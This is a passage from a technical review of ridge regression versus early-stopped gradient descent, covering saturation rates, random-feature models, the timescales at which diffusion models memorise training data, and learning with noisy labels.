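These results keep the number of input variables d fixed as n grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions*, let n grow as d^γ, with inputs uniform on a sphere and kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. They derived the exact rate of tuned ridge and found that, for r > 1/2 and at least some values of γ, it is slower than their lower bound for all methods. They conjectured that other methods could reach that bound.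 Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, proved that gradient flow reaches it for every r > 0, up to logarithmic factors.

Ridge therefore saturates once r exceeds 1/2, rather than 1 as in fixed dimension. More generally, a method with qualification τ saturates once r exceeds τ/2, rather than τ.

The thousand-direction example helps to explain why. In large dimensions the eigenvalues form widely separated groups: one eigenvalue of order 1, about d of order 1/d, about d² of order 1/d², and so on. Suppose that r = 1 and n = d². With λ between the first two groups, ridge leaves out about λ² of the signal at the top. In the second group it fits noise of about

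(1/n) · d · (1/(dλ))² = 1/(d³λ²).

The best compromise for ridge is λ = d^(−3/4), which gives an error of order d^(−3/2), or n^(−3/4). Gradient flow stopped at t = ln d leaves out only d^(−2) of the signal in the leading directions and fits even less noise in the second group, so its error is of order d^(−2), or 1/n. The signal missed in the second group is also of order d^(−2), so it does not change either rate.

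With a power-law spectrum, some eigenvalues always lie near λ. For r < 1, the signal lost in those directions outweighs the signal lost in the leading directions, so ridge's prediction error converges at a rate no worse than gradient flow's. If the eigenvalues fall into widely spaced groups, there may be none near λ, and then the loss in the leading directions matters sooner.

Ridge falls behind gradient flow only at some sample sizes. For r = 1, the formulas of Lu and colleagues give a slower rate for ridge when n is between d and d³ or between d⁴ and d⁶, but the same rate for both methods between d³ and d⁴. The sphere is a special case, chosen because its eigenfunctions are known explicitly. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the saturation result to product kernels, so the result does not depend on the sphere's geometry.

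### Gradient descent is always within a constant factor of ridge

The rates above describe whole classes of problems. Wu and colleagues instead compare the out-of-sample errors of the two methods on each problem separately. Their bound for gradient descent uses the same kind of effective ridge strength as the bound for ridge given earlier, with 1/t in place of λ:

λ_eff = 1/t + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} ρ_i.

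The critical index k, again the smallest index at which this quantity is at least a certain constant times ρ_{k+1}, separates the directions that gradient descent largely fits from those that it largely ignores. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

λ_eff² Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/ρ_i + Σ_{i>k} ρ_iβ_i² + σ²D/n, where D = k + Σ_{i>k} ρ_i²/λ_eff².

The first term is the signal lost to shrinkage in the leading k directions, the second is the signal in the remaining directions, and the third comes from fitting noise. D is an effective number of fitted directions.

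Ridge at λ = 1/t has the same upper bound, and earlier work had established a lower bound for ridge of the same form, except that its noise term cannot exceed σ². Wu and colleagues use this lower bound to prove that for every λ ≥ 0 there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's error is at most a constant times ridge's error.

The proof has two cases. If D/n is small, gradient descent stops at t = 1/λ, and the upper bound on its error matches the lower bound for ridge. If D/n is large, ridge has fitted so much noise that its error is at least a constant times σ². Not training at all then gives an error within a constant factor of ridge's, because the theorem assumes that the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise.

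The full assumptions are:

- The examples are independent draws from one population. Along the population eigenvectors, after rescaling to variance 1, the coordinates are independent and have light (subgaussian) tails.
- The true relation is linear, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ² at every input.
- The true coefficients come from a distribution with no correlation between eigen-directions. Their typical size can vary between directions in any way.
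- The variance of the true predictions, Σ_i ρ_iβ_i², is at most bσ² for some constant b.
- The step size is at most 1/s₁.

Normally distributed inputs satisfy the first condition. Kernel features usually do not, because they are all functions of the same input. Wu and colleagues describe the independence requirement as somewhat restrictive. The third condition is technical, and one can replace it with a symmetry condition on the inputs, but the comparison is then between a high-probability bound for gradient descent and a bound on ridge's average error.

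The constant depends only on b and the tails of the inputs, so it does not change with n, the number of features or the spectrum. Wu and colleagues do not calculate it, but they note that it can exceed 1.69, the figure for an isotropic signal. The theorem therefore shows that replacing ridge with gradient descent does not slow the rate at which the error falls, but it does not rule out that the error doubles.

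Ridge has no such guarantee relative to gradient descent, which can do much better. Wu and colleagues needed a second bound to show this, because the first contains the same λ_eff² term as ridge. In the second bound, the signal lost in the leading directions falls exponentially with training time, down to a remainder caused by sampling error in the inputs. For power-law spectra with a > 1, this remainder is small enough for gradient descent to reach the best possible worst-case rate, n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), at every r ≥ 0, whereas ridge reaches it only for r ≤ 1.

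The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two rates at a million examples, ignoring constants.

| a | r | Gradient descent | Ridge | Ridge error / gradient descent error at n = 10⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−4/5) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | n^(−8/9) | n^(−4/5) | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4 | n^(−16/17) | n^(−4/5) | 7.0 |
| 1.2 | 2 | n^(−0.83) | n^(−0.71) | 5.4 |
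| 4 | 2 | n^(−16/17) | n^(−8/9) | 2.1 |

For a = 2 and r = 2, the difference between n^(−8/9) and n^(−4/5) is easy to miss at ordinary sample sizes, because the ratio is only 1.8 at a thousand examples. Ridge has a larger disadvantage when the spectrum decays slowly or the signal is very concentrated.

The best ridge strength λ and stopping time t also move away from λ = 1/t. In the same case, the theory gives a best t of n^(2/9) and a best λ of n^(−2/5). With a million examples, these are about 21.5 and 0.004, so the best λ is less than a tenth of 1/t. In the thousand-direction example, the best λ is also well below 1/t, at 0.032 compared with 0.17.

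Fitting ridge repeatedly to its own residuals raises the qualification and can be done with the same software. Two rounds have qualification 2, which is enough for r = 2 in fixed dimension. Kim and colleagues prove upper and lower error bounds for this method that hold for all λ and any number of rounds, generalising the bounds for ordinary ridge.

### A ridge that no stopping time removes

The sum (1/n) Σ_{i>k} ρ_i in the effective ridge strength does not depend on t, so longer training cannot reduce it. It comes from the weak directions. Write ridge in its equivalent form

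b = X'(XX' + nλI)⁻¹y,

where XX' contains the inner products between training examples. When there are very many weak directions, the parts of two different examples in those directions are almost perpendicular, and each part has a squared length close to T = Σ_{i>k} ρ_i. The weak directions therefore add approximately T·I to XX', just as a ridge penalty with nλ = T would.

Gradient flow fits part of each label through the weak directions, where each example has a nearly unique combination of features. That part of the fit is almost useless for new inputs, and it is missing from the coefficients in the leading directions.

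Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Let ℓ be the critical index computed with T/n alone, without 1/t. At any stopping time, gradient descent's average error is at least a constant times

(T/n)² Σ_{i≤ℓ} β_i²/ρ_i + Σ_{i>ℓ} ρ_iβ_i² + σ² min(D/n, 1), with T = Σ_{i>ℓ} ρ_i.

The first two terms are the bias that remains after training to convergence. This result also requires the rescaled inputs to have symmetric distributions.

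The example has one eigenvalue of n^(−0.9), at least n² − 1 equal eigenvalues that sum to about 1, and a signal entirely in the first direction. The true coefficient is n^0.45, so the true predictions have variance 1. The equal eigenvalues together act as a ridge of about 1/n, so even at convergence the fit leaves out about 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the signal. Without label noise, this gives an error of about 0.11 with a thousand examples and 0.04 with a million. In general the error falls no faster than n^(−0.2), although stochastic gradient descent with one pass through the data achieves an error of order log(n)/n.

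Ridge with λ ≥ 0 has the same problem, because its penalty adds to the tail's. In the earlier example with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, gradient flow leaves about 9% of the leading coefficient unfitted even at convergence, and ridge at λ = 0.0316 leaves 12%. With the signal along the first direction, the errors are about 0.8% and 1.4% of the squared coefficient, so most of gradient flow's exponential advantage is gone.

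By contrast, a rapidly decaying tail adds little error. For ρ_i = 1/i² and a thousand training examples, the tail's contribution is of order 10^(−6). In the thousand-direction case, the weak population eigenvalues would sum to 1, so with a thousand training examples the tail would act as a ridge of about 0.001. This would leave out 0.1% of the signal and add about 10^(−6) to the error.

A negative ridge strength λ can offset part of the tail's contribution, and for some problems with little noise the best λ is negative. Wu and colleagues exclude this case from their comparison. They conjecture that gradient descent could match negative ridge with step sizes between 1/s₁ and 2/s₁, at which the coefficients oscillate while the training loss still falls.

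### Why Richards and colleagues favour ridge for fast-decaying spectra

Richards and colleagues found that ridge can beat gradient descent by an arbitrarily large factor when a > 1. This is compatible with the constant-factor theorem because the two results concern different signals and different measures of success.

| | Wu and colleagues | Richards and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | any sizes across eigen-directions | isotropic |
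| Error | prediction on new inputs | coefficients, with fixed training inputs |
| Step size | any constant step up to 1/s₁ | 1/(kλ_min), for k steps |
| Choice of setting | a stopping time for each λ | best of k iterates against best of k values of λ |
| Quantity compared | total error | error in excess of tuned ridge |

Here λ_min is a known lower bound on λ*.

When the expected coefficients are equal in every direction and ρ_i = i^(−a), the source condition holds only for r below (a − 1)/(2a), which is less than one half. Ridge does not saturate in that range.

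The factor is unlimited because it compares excess errors. As k grows, the closest of the evenly spaced values of λ approaches λ*, and ridge's excess error falls roughly as 1/k². Gradient descent's excess error stops falling at a positive value because no stopping time exactly reproduces the optimal shrinkage factors. For fast-decaying power-law and exponential spectra, Richards and colleagues prove that the ratio of gradient descent's excess error to ridge's is at least of order (λ*k)² once k is large enough.

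Suppose that tuned ridge has an error of 1, the best ridge fit on the grid has 1.00001, and the best gradient descent iterate has 1.01. Gradient descent's excess error over tuned ridge is then 1,000 times that of the grid fit, but its total error, which Wu and colleagues would compare, is about 1.01 times as large.

The step size matters most when a is below 1. In that case, if there are enough directions, nearly all the eigenvalues are far below λ*, where the two methods agree closely at λ = 1/t. The excess error therefore comes mainly from the gap between the ideal setting and the nearest available one.

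With λ* = 0.02, λ_min = 0.01, k = 1,000 and a step size of 0.1, the ideal stopping time is about 50, so one step there changes the amount kept in a weak direction by 0.2%. The ridge values are about 0.001 apart, so moving to the next value near 0.02 changes that amount by 5%. Gradient descent's candidate solutions are therefore about 25 times more closely spaced near the optimum, which can make its excess error hundreds of times smaller. On a logarithmic grid, neighbouring ridge strengths would differ by only about 0.5%, but Richards and colleagues prove that gradient descent can still do better for slowly decaying spectra.

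They also simulated slowly decaying spectra with random inputs, using 200,000 examples, 5,000 features and ten settings for each method. Gradient descent's excess error relative to ridge's fell as λ* decreased and rose with *a*, as their theory for fixed inputs predicts. They conjecture that gradient descent has the advantage again when decay is extremely fast, with *a* much larger than log *k*.

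## Random-feature models: reading the training time off the spectrum

In a random-feature model, the eigenvalues depend on the number of features, the number of examples and the dimension of the inputs, so whoever builds the model partly chooses them. We can use these three numbers to estimate when gradient flow will have learned the useful part of the labels and when it will start to fit the rest.

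### Least squares on random features

A random-feature model takes an input x with d coordinates. Its first layer multiplies x by a p × d matrix W of random normal weights, divides by √d, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, such as tanh, to each entry. The resulting p values are the features. The model outputs their weighted sum, with weights b, and training changes only b.

If the rows of X hold the features of the n training inputs, the squared loss is (1/2n)||y − Xb||². The nonlinearity affects only the entries of X, so training the output layer is ordinary least squares. Both shrinkage factors therefore apply unchanged, with s_i the eigenvalues of X'X/n.

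The eigenvalues now have a different origin. Suppose that the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates and that φ(z) averages to zero for a standard normal z. Let μ be the average of zφ(z), which measures the linear part of φ. The variance of the nonlinear part is then ν², the average of φ(z)² minus μ². For tanh, μ = 0.606 and ν² = 0.027.

When n, p and d are all large, a result called the Gaussian equivalence principle allows us to calculate errors as if

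X = μ · (inputs)W'/√d + νΩ

where Ω is an n × p matrix of independent standard normal numbers. The nonlinear part of the features thus acts like added noise. It helps the model fit the training labels but carries no usable information about a new input.

If n and p are both much larger than d, the linear part produces d eigenvalues near μ²p/d. The noise produces the other nonzero eigenvalues, which lie roughly between ν²(1 − √(p/n))² and ν²(1 + √(p/n))². Doubling the number of features doubles the top eigenvalues, so the same fit in those directions needs half the training time or twice the ridge strength. At p = n the lower limit reaches zero. Some directions then have tiny eigenvalues s, and the variance of the full fit along them, σ²/(ns), becomes very large.

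### The full training path

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, gave the first exact solution for the errors of this model at every training time. Their labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, y = β'x/√d + noise, so β here weights the inputs and not the features. In the notation used here, the expected squared error on a new noisy label is

σ² + ||β/√d − μW'b/√d||² + ν²||b||².

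The middle term is the error in the linear part. The last term comes from the noise in the new input's features and has the same form as a ridge penalty, so long coefficient vectors reduce accuracy on new inputs even though the training loss does not penalise them.

To follow this error over time, Bodin and Macris let n, p and d grow in fixed proportion. The training and test errors then become integrals over spectral densities, and solving ten algebraic equations gives these densities. The solution also covers gradient flow with a ridge penalty. Their derivation assumes that certain random quantities converge to their averages, and the resulting curves closely matched simulations.

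The test error of a fully trained model peaks sharply at p = n. Stopping between about t = 1 and t = 10 avoids the peak, and the error even dips there. With p much larger than n, the test error falls in two steps, the second long after the training error has levelled off. For p = 6d, n = 3d and a small ridge penalty, the test error falls, rises to a broad hump and falls again. The second fall takes so long that it is visible only on a logarithmic time axis.

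Much of the late improvement in these runs probably occurs because they started from large random weights, so it may not mean that training past the first rise helps in general. When p > n, at least p − n directions have a zero eigenvalue, so the data do not change the weights there. Only the penalty shrinks them, at rate λ, over a time of about 1/λ. Until they shrink, they add to the last term of the error formula. In a run that starts at zero, the weights in these directions stay at zero, so the error cannot improve in this way.

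### Diffusion models as a least-squares problem

Later work applied the same approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, we take an example x, draw standard normal noise ξ, and form the noisy input

√(1 − Δ) · x + √Δ · ξ

where Δ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. The label is −ξ/√Δ. The best possible prediction of this label is the score, a vector that points towards more probable inputs. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the learned score.

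If the model predicts the training labels as well as any function can, it learns the score of the n training examples. It then reproduces those examples when generating, which is called memorisation. A useful model has to learn the score of the population instead.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, analysed a random-feature model of the score at a fixed noise level. The score has d coordinates, so there are d least-squares problems with the same design matrix. Each training example appears with infinitely many noisy copies, so X'X/n is replaced by its average over those copies. Training starts at zero, and the shrinkage factor is again 1 − exp(−ts). Their training time τ corresponds to t = 2Δτd/p.

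The bias and variance formulas from earlier sections don't apply here, because they assumed noise independent of the inputs, and here the label is the noise we added to the input. But the shrinkage factors don't depend on that assumption, so they still give an exact comparison with ridge.

### Two groups of eigenvalues and two training times

The noise-like part of the features now has two components. One, with variance v², is shared by all noisy copies of an example, and the other, with variance u², differs from copy to copy, so ν² = v² + u². When the inputs have variance 1, p > n, and n is much larger than d, Bonnaire and colleagues find three sets of eigenvalues.

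| Directions | Number | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper group | d | ν² + μ²(√(p/d) − 1)² to ν² + μ²(√(p/d) + 1)² |
| Lower group | n | u² + v²(√(p/n) − 1)² to u² + v²(√(p/n) + 1)² |
| Rest | p − n − d | u² |

The labels have no component in the last set, so weights that start at zero stay there under both methods.

As an example, take tanh features with d = 100, n = 1,600, p = 25,600 and Δ = 0.18. Then μ² = 0.367, v² ≈ 0.0139 and u² ≈ 0.0135. The upper group runs from about 83 to 106, with an average of 94, and the lower group from 0.14 to 0.36. (These are limits for large n/d. With 16 examples per input dimension, sampling error spreads the upper group somewhat further.)

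Gradient flow fits the upper group first. These directions contain the global shape of the distribution, and the training and test losses fall together while the model learns them. In the lower group, the model then fits features specific to each example, and the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises.

The upper eigenvalues are about μ²p/d and do not depend on n, so neither does the time at which the model starts to generalise. When p is much larger than n, the lower eigenvalues are about v²p/n, so the time at which it memorises grows in proportion to n. Bonnaire and colleagues write the two times as

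τ_gen: of order 1

τ_mem: (p/d)/(Δ s_min)

where s_min is the smallest eigenvalue in the lower group. In the units used here, τ_mem corresponds to t = 2/s_min. Between the two times lies a window in which one can stop with a good model, and it widens linearly as n grows.

They simulated the model with d = 100, p = 6,400 and n between 400 and 3,200 examples. When they rescaled time by τ_mem, the training and test losses separated at roughly the same point across the simulations. If n is greater than p, the model can't represent the score of the individual examples, so even a fully trained model overfits only mildly.

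### The directions that memorise

The lower group has n directions, but most of them contribute almost nothing to memorisation. This follows from results for kernel methods, which correspond to infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed during training. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) find d large eigenvalues for the global features and only d small ones for the memorised part. With many noisy copies per example and data of variance 1, the small eigenvalues are proportional to Δ/n.

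The factor Δ does not appear in the approximation v²p/n, but one can derive it for random features too. Suppose that p is much larger than n and n much larger than d. The average matrix then pairs each of the d input directions with one combination of the n sample-specific parts. Leaving aside u², which adds equally to every eigenvalue, each pair has the 2 × 2 matrix with

diagonal entries: μ²p/d and v²p/n

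off-diagonal entries: √(1 − Δ) · μvp/√(nd).

Its larger eigenvalue is about μ²p/d. Its determinant is Δμ²v²p²/(nd), and dividing by the larger eigenvalue gives Δv²p/n for the smaller. The memorising eigenvalue is therefore about

u² + Δv²p/n.

The other n − d directions have eigenvalues near v²p/n, but the labels have almost no component there. In the example, the memorising eigenvalue is about 0.05, below the range of 0.14 to 0.36. The formula for τ_mem gives t ≈ 14, but gradient flow has fitted about half of the memorised part by then, so τ_mem is better treated as a time scale than as a safe stopping time.

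This does not contradict the simulations by Bonnaire and colleagues. At their sizes and noise level, the memorising eigenvalue and the lower edge of the group differ by a factor of about three at most, which is hard to see on a logarithmic time axis. The difference matters at low noise, though. They concluded that the ratio of the two times does not depend on the noise level when p is much larger than n. With the extra factor, the ratio grows as the noise falls, because u² also shrinks roughly in proportion to Δ.

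Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. At low noise, the noisy training set consists of n small, separate clouds, each holding 1/n of the total probability. To memorise, the model must learn a sharp pull towards the centre of every cloud. They test the kernel on functions with this local shape and find an average eigenvalue of order δ^ω/n, where δ is the standard deviation of the noise and ω describes how smooth the kernel is at short distances. Memorising therefore takes time of order at least n/δ^ω.

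For random-feature kernels, ω = 2, which agrees with the factor Δ above. For the kernel of a wide network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), ω = 1, so memorisation comes sooner at low noise. Favero and colleagues confirmed the dependence on both n and δ in networks with one hidden layer, and the scaling also held when the hidden layer learned its own features.

The training times also depend on the variance of the data. In the kernel model of Urfin and colleagues, a data direction with variance κ has variance κ' = (1 − Δ)κ + Δ after we add noise. The direction's large eigenvalue is proportional to κ', and its memorising eigenvalue contains a term proportional to Δ/κ'. The model therefore learns low-variance directions last and memorises them first, so they have the shortest window between learning and memorisation.

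### A ridge strength inside the window

Ridge can approximate a run stopped inside the window if λ lies between the two relevant eigenvalues, 94 and 0.05 in the example. The table uses λ = 1/t.

| Stopping time t | λ | Flow keeps at s = 94 | Ridge keeps at s = 94 | Flow keeps at s = 0.05 | Ridge keeps at s = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.1% | 82.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
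| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 97.9% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 22% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Ridge with λ = 2 is a good substitute for a run stopped at t = 0.5. It fits almost the same small part of the memorising component, and its global part is about 2% weaker. The earlier bounds for two groups of eigenvalues imply that the two factors agree to within 0.05 for stopping times between about 0.2 and 9.

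A run stopped at t = 0.05 is also inside the window, but ridge with λ = 1/t = 20 matches it poorly, because it makes the global part of the score about 17% too weak. For data with variance 1, the true score is −x, and a model that learns −gx at every noise level generates points with variance 1/(2g − 1). With g = 0.83, that variance would be about 1.5, so the points would be far too spread out. Again, λ = 2 is the better choice. It brings the global part to within about one percentage point of the stopped run and still keeps only 2.4% of the memorising part.

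At the geometric mean of the two eigenvalues, where ridge separates the components best, it leaves out a fraction of the global part equal to about the square root of their ratio. If u² is negligible, this fraction is

(v/μ)√(Δd/n).

Quadrupling the number of examples halves this error, whereas the corresponding error of gradient flow falls roughly as ln(n/d)/(n/d). Applying ridge twice with λ = 4 keeps 99.8% of the global part and about 2.4% of the memorising part.

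With a penalty of λ = 2 in the loss, gradient flow never starts to memorise. The components along the memorising directions converge at rate s + λ ≈ 2.05, so by t = 2 they are within about 2% of their final, heavily shrunken values.

Many implementations divide each feature by √p, and the λ that matches a ridge strength of 2 is then 2/25,600, or about 0.00008.

The memorising eigenvalue also changes with the noise level, while the upper group of eigenvalues hardly changes for data with variance 1. A λ that prevents memorisation at one noise level therefore also prevents it at lower ones.

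Urfin and colleagues also tried penalising only the memorising part of the spectrum. This suppressed memorisation in trained image networks whose features were not fixed. In a linear model, such a penalty would remove the main weakness of ridge, because it would not shrink the global directions.

### What a fully trained model shows

George, Veiga and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, study the same model but only the minimiser of the loss with a ridge penalty. They calculate the minimiser's training and test errors exactly in the limit of large n, p and d. Their λ is the same as the one here.

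Most of George and colleagues' curves use λ = 0.001. In the tanh example, this corresponds to t = 1,000 and keeps 98% of the memorising part, so it is far outside the window. As expected, they find memorisation whenever p is well above n. The test error is small for p well below n and rises rapidly around p = n. They describe their results as the limit of infinite training time and find them consistent with those of Bonnaire and colleagues.

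At low noise, raising λ increases the training error and reduces the test error, as one would expect when λ rises past the memorising eigenvalue. Near a training example, the memorised score is of order 1/√Δ, and the penalty keeps the weights too small to produce it. The number of features at which memorisation begins therefore depends on λ as well as on the model and the data, just as it depends on t without a penalty.

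They also vary m, the number of noisy copies per example. With m = 1, the problem resembles ordinary regression. The test error peaks at p = n and falls again for larger p, and the model doesn't memorise. A larger λ flattens the peak. Increasing m worsens memorisation when p > n but improves the learned score when p < n.

In a test with normally distributed data, George and colleagues started the generation process near a training example and counted how often it returned to that example. With m = 50, it often returned when p was greater than n, and never when p was smaller. An image network trained for 4,000 epochs on pictures of clothing also copied more when m was larger or the training set was smaller.

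Practical training draws new noise each time it visits an example, so m grows with the number of epochs, and the infinite-copy analysis describes a long run better than the m = 1 analysis does. For m = 1, Urfin and colleagues find no separate group of memorising eigenvalues. A user who tests λ on a data set with one fixed noisy copy per example would therefore miss the problem that the penalty is meant to solve.

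### Trained networks and the stage before copying

The formulas assume a fixed first layer, but training proceeds on a similar timescale in networks that train all their layers. Bonnaire and colleagues trained image networks with about 4 million parameters on small grey-scale photographs of faces. They measured the quality of the generated images and counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

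Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps for every training set size. Copies began to appear after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% were at 1.62 million. By extrapolation, the window between good quality and copying closes at roughly 330 training images, where the network would start to copy as soon as its images became good.

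Both times were inversely proportional to the network's width, measured by its number of channels. Wider random-feature models also learn faster, because their eigenvalues grow with p. The onset was still proportional to n when every step used the full training set, so that each image appeared once per step regardless of n. Seeing each image less often therefore does not fully explain the delay with larger n.

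Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a wider range of models. They trained image networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour images, and a text model with about 165 million parameters on subsets of a Wikipedia-based data set. In another experiment, they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and started generation from the same noise. The two models produced nearly identical images until memorisation began, after which each model's images became more like its own training set. Until then, what the models learned evidently depended little on the particular examples.

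When to stop depends on whether one wants to avoid overfitting or only copying. In the face experiments, the training and test losses separated well before the first copies appeared, so the model overfitted for some time without copying. Bonnaire and colleagues explain that a network must fit much of the memorised score before it generates a copy of a training image. Using the test loss to choose t, or λ in a linear model, therefore leads to stronger regularisation than only checking for copies.

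Favero and colleagues treat the point where the losses separate as the onset of memorisation, and in their experiments the number of copies rose steadily from there. For the model trained on 16,384 images, quality also peaked around that time, so stopping there gave good images and no copies.

The training window before memorisation can close before the model has learned everything useful. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. For one grammar, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 strings. With 16,384 strings, the network produced mostly valid new strings before it began to memorise. With 256, it produced valid strings only by copying its training data. For a deeper grammar that requires about 10,000 strings, a network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels of rules but never the deepest. Early stopping could prevent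 copying in that case, but at no stopping time had the network learned the whole grammar. In a linear model, ridge would have the same limit, because any λ small enough to fit a weak useful direction also fits memorising directions with equal or larger eigenvalues.

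## Deciding between stopping and a penalty when labels are wrong

The usual advice for wrong labels is to stop training before the model fits them. We can compare early stopping with adding a ridge penalty and with training to the end in two solvable models. In the first, some labels are random. In the second, a weaker model produced all the labels, so its errors follow a pattern.

### A rule with random exceptions

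*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced the first model to study how a learner can pick up a rule and also store isolated facts. The inputs have d coordinates and no preferred direction. The rule labels each input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score g = w'x/√d, where w is a hidden vector. A fraction ε of the training labels are instead set to +1 or −1 at random. The test error is the share of new inputs whose rule label the trained model gets wrong.

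Farné and colleagues analysed penalised fits. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová followed gradient flow with squared loss and no penalty. Both papers use kernels k(r) that depend only on r, the inner product of two inputs divided by d.

For large d, two different training inputs are almost perpendicular, so r is close to zero and k(r) is close to k(0) + μ²r, where μ² is the slope of k at zero. An input compared with itself has r = 1. Its kernel value exceeds the straight line by

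ν² = k(1) − k(0) − μ².

The n × n kernel matrix is therefore approximately μ² times the matrix of similarities, plus ν² times the identity. (A constant term is also present, but it does not affect the errors in the limit of large n and d.) For a very wide random-feature model, μ² and ν² are the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, as in the previous section.

The ratio R = ν²/μ² determines what happens during training. Let h be an eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities. The kernel matrix has the corresponding eigenvalue μ²(h + R), so gradient flow fits the labels along that direction at a rate proportional to h + R. A new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so the ν² part contributes nothing to its prediction. Only the fraction h/(h + R) of the fit carries over. The factors that matter for new inputs are therefore

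gradient flow: [h/(h + R)] · [1 − exp(−τ(h + R))], with τ = μ²t/n

ridge: h/(h + R + nλ/μ²).

With no penalty and unlimited training, both equal h/(h + R), which is what ridge regression on the raw inputs gives with nλ = R. The nonlinear part of the kernel thus acts as a built-in ridge, in the same way as the many weak directions described earlier.

### The critical ratio

To find the best value of R, split each label into a part proportional to the score and a remainder:

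y = a·g + remainder, with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

Here √(2/π) is the mean absolute value of a standard normal score, and the random labels contribute nothing to a. Since y² = 1, the remainder has variance 1 − a². It is uncorrelated with the score and, for large d, almost uncorrelated between examples, so it acts as noise in least squares. Some of this noise is present even at ε = 0, because the label records only the score's sign, not its size.

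The signal is isotropic, so the best ridge strength is λ* = σ²p/(nr²), as derived earlier. The features are the d coordinates divided by √d, the coefficient vector is a·w with expected squared length a²d, and σ² = 1 − a². This gives nλ* = (1 − a²)/a². Full training is therefore best when the built-in ridge has exactly this value:

R_c = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

When a fifth of the labels are random (ε = 0.2), a is 0.638 and R_c is 1.45. R_c is 0.57 with no random labels and 5.3 when half of the labels are random.

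If R is below R_c, the kernel shrinks too little. The test error falls to a minimum at some finite time and eventually rises, so early stopping helps. At R = R_c, the error falls throughout training, and the fully trained model has the lowest error that any kernel in this family reaches at any time. If R is above R_c, full training is again the best choice for that kernel, but the kernel shrinks too much and the final error is higher than at R_c. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove all three cases for the limit of large n and d. In all three cases, the fully trained model fits every random label exactly.

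The critical ratio does not depend on the number of examples or, if training starts from random coefficients, on their size. It also stays the same when the input coordinates are correlated, provided that no single direction dominates and w remains isotropic. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová exclude rules aligned with particular eigen-directions.

R is small for common activation functions, at about 0.07 for tanh, 0.09 for the error function (another S-shaped curve), 0.36 for ReLU and 0.57 for the sign function. All four values are below R_c for every positive ε, so in this model a wide random-feature network with one of these activations always benefits from early stopping. The kernel exp(−c(1 − r)) has R = (e^c − 1 − c)/c, which can take any positive value and reaches R_c for ε = 0.2 at c ≈ 1.59.

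With the kernel fixed and R = 1.89, early stopping begins to help once more than 26% of the labels are random.

### Why a ridge can reach an error that stopping cannot

When R is below R_c, a ridge penalty can supply the missing amount. Setting

λ = μ²(R_c − R)/n

turns the ridge factor into h/(h + R_c), which is the factor of the critical kernel after full training. This is the optimal penalty that Farné and colleagues found. All kernels below the critical ratio therefore reach the same test error once λ is tuned. For kernels above it, the formula calls for a negative ridge strength, which Farné and colleagues exclude to keep the optimisation problem strictly convex.

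No stopping time achieves this error. The test error is the angle between the learned weight vector and w, divided by π. If F is the factor for new inputs, and ⟨·⟩ is an average over the n eigenvalues h, the squared cosine of that angle for a run that starts at zero is

(n/d) · ⟨F⟩²/⟨(1 + R_c/h)F²⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most (n/d)⟨h/(h + R_c)⟩, and it reaches that value only if F is proportional to h/(h + R_c). For gradient flow at a finite time, this would require

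(h + R_c)[1 − exp(−τ(h + R))] = C(h + R)

for some constant C. The right-hand side is a straight line in h and the left-hand side is a curve, so they cannot agree over a whole range of eigenvalues.

The table gives test errors calculated from these formulas for ε = 0.2, twice as many examples as input coordinates, and gradient flow starting at zero.

| Kernel | R | Full training | Best stopping time | Best ridge |
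| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error function | 0.09 | 26.9% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 25.6% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| exp(−1.59(1 − r)) | 1.45 | 24.8% | no stopping | no penalty |
| exp(−3(1 − r)) | 5.36 | 25.3% | no stopping | no penalty |

For the error function, the best stopped model is 0.013 percentage points worse than the best ridge model. This is consistent with the theorem, but the difference is far too small to matter. Training to the end is 2.1 points worse. The usual calibration, λt = 1, also works well here. The best stopping time is τ = 0.80 and the best ridge strength is 1.36μ²/n, so λt is about 1.09.

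A random start gives a better reason to prefer the penalty, because a run that stops early keeps some of the scatter from its initial coefficients, while a penalised run that continues to convergence keeps none. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's calculations, the gap between the best stopped model and the critical kernel was easier to see with random initial coefficients than with a start at zero.

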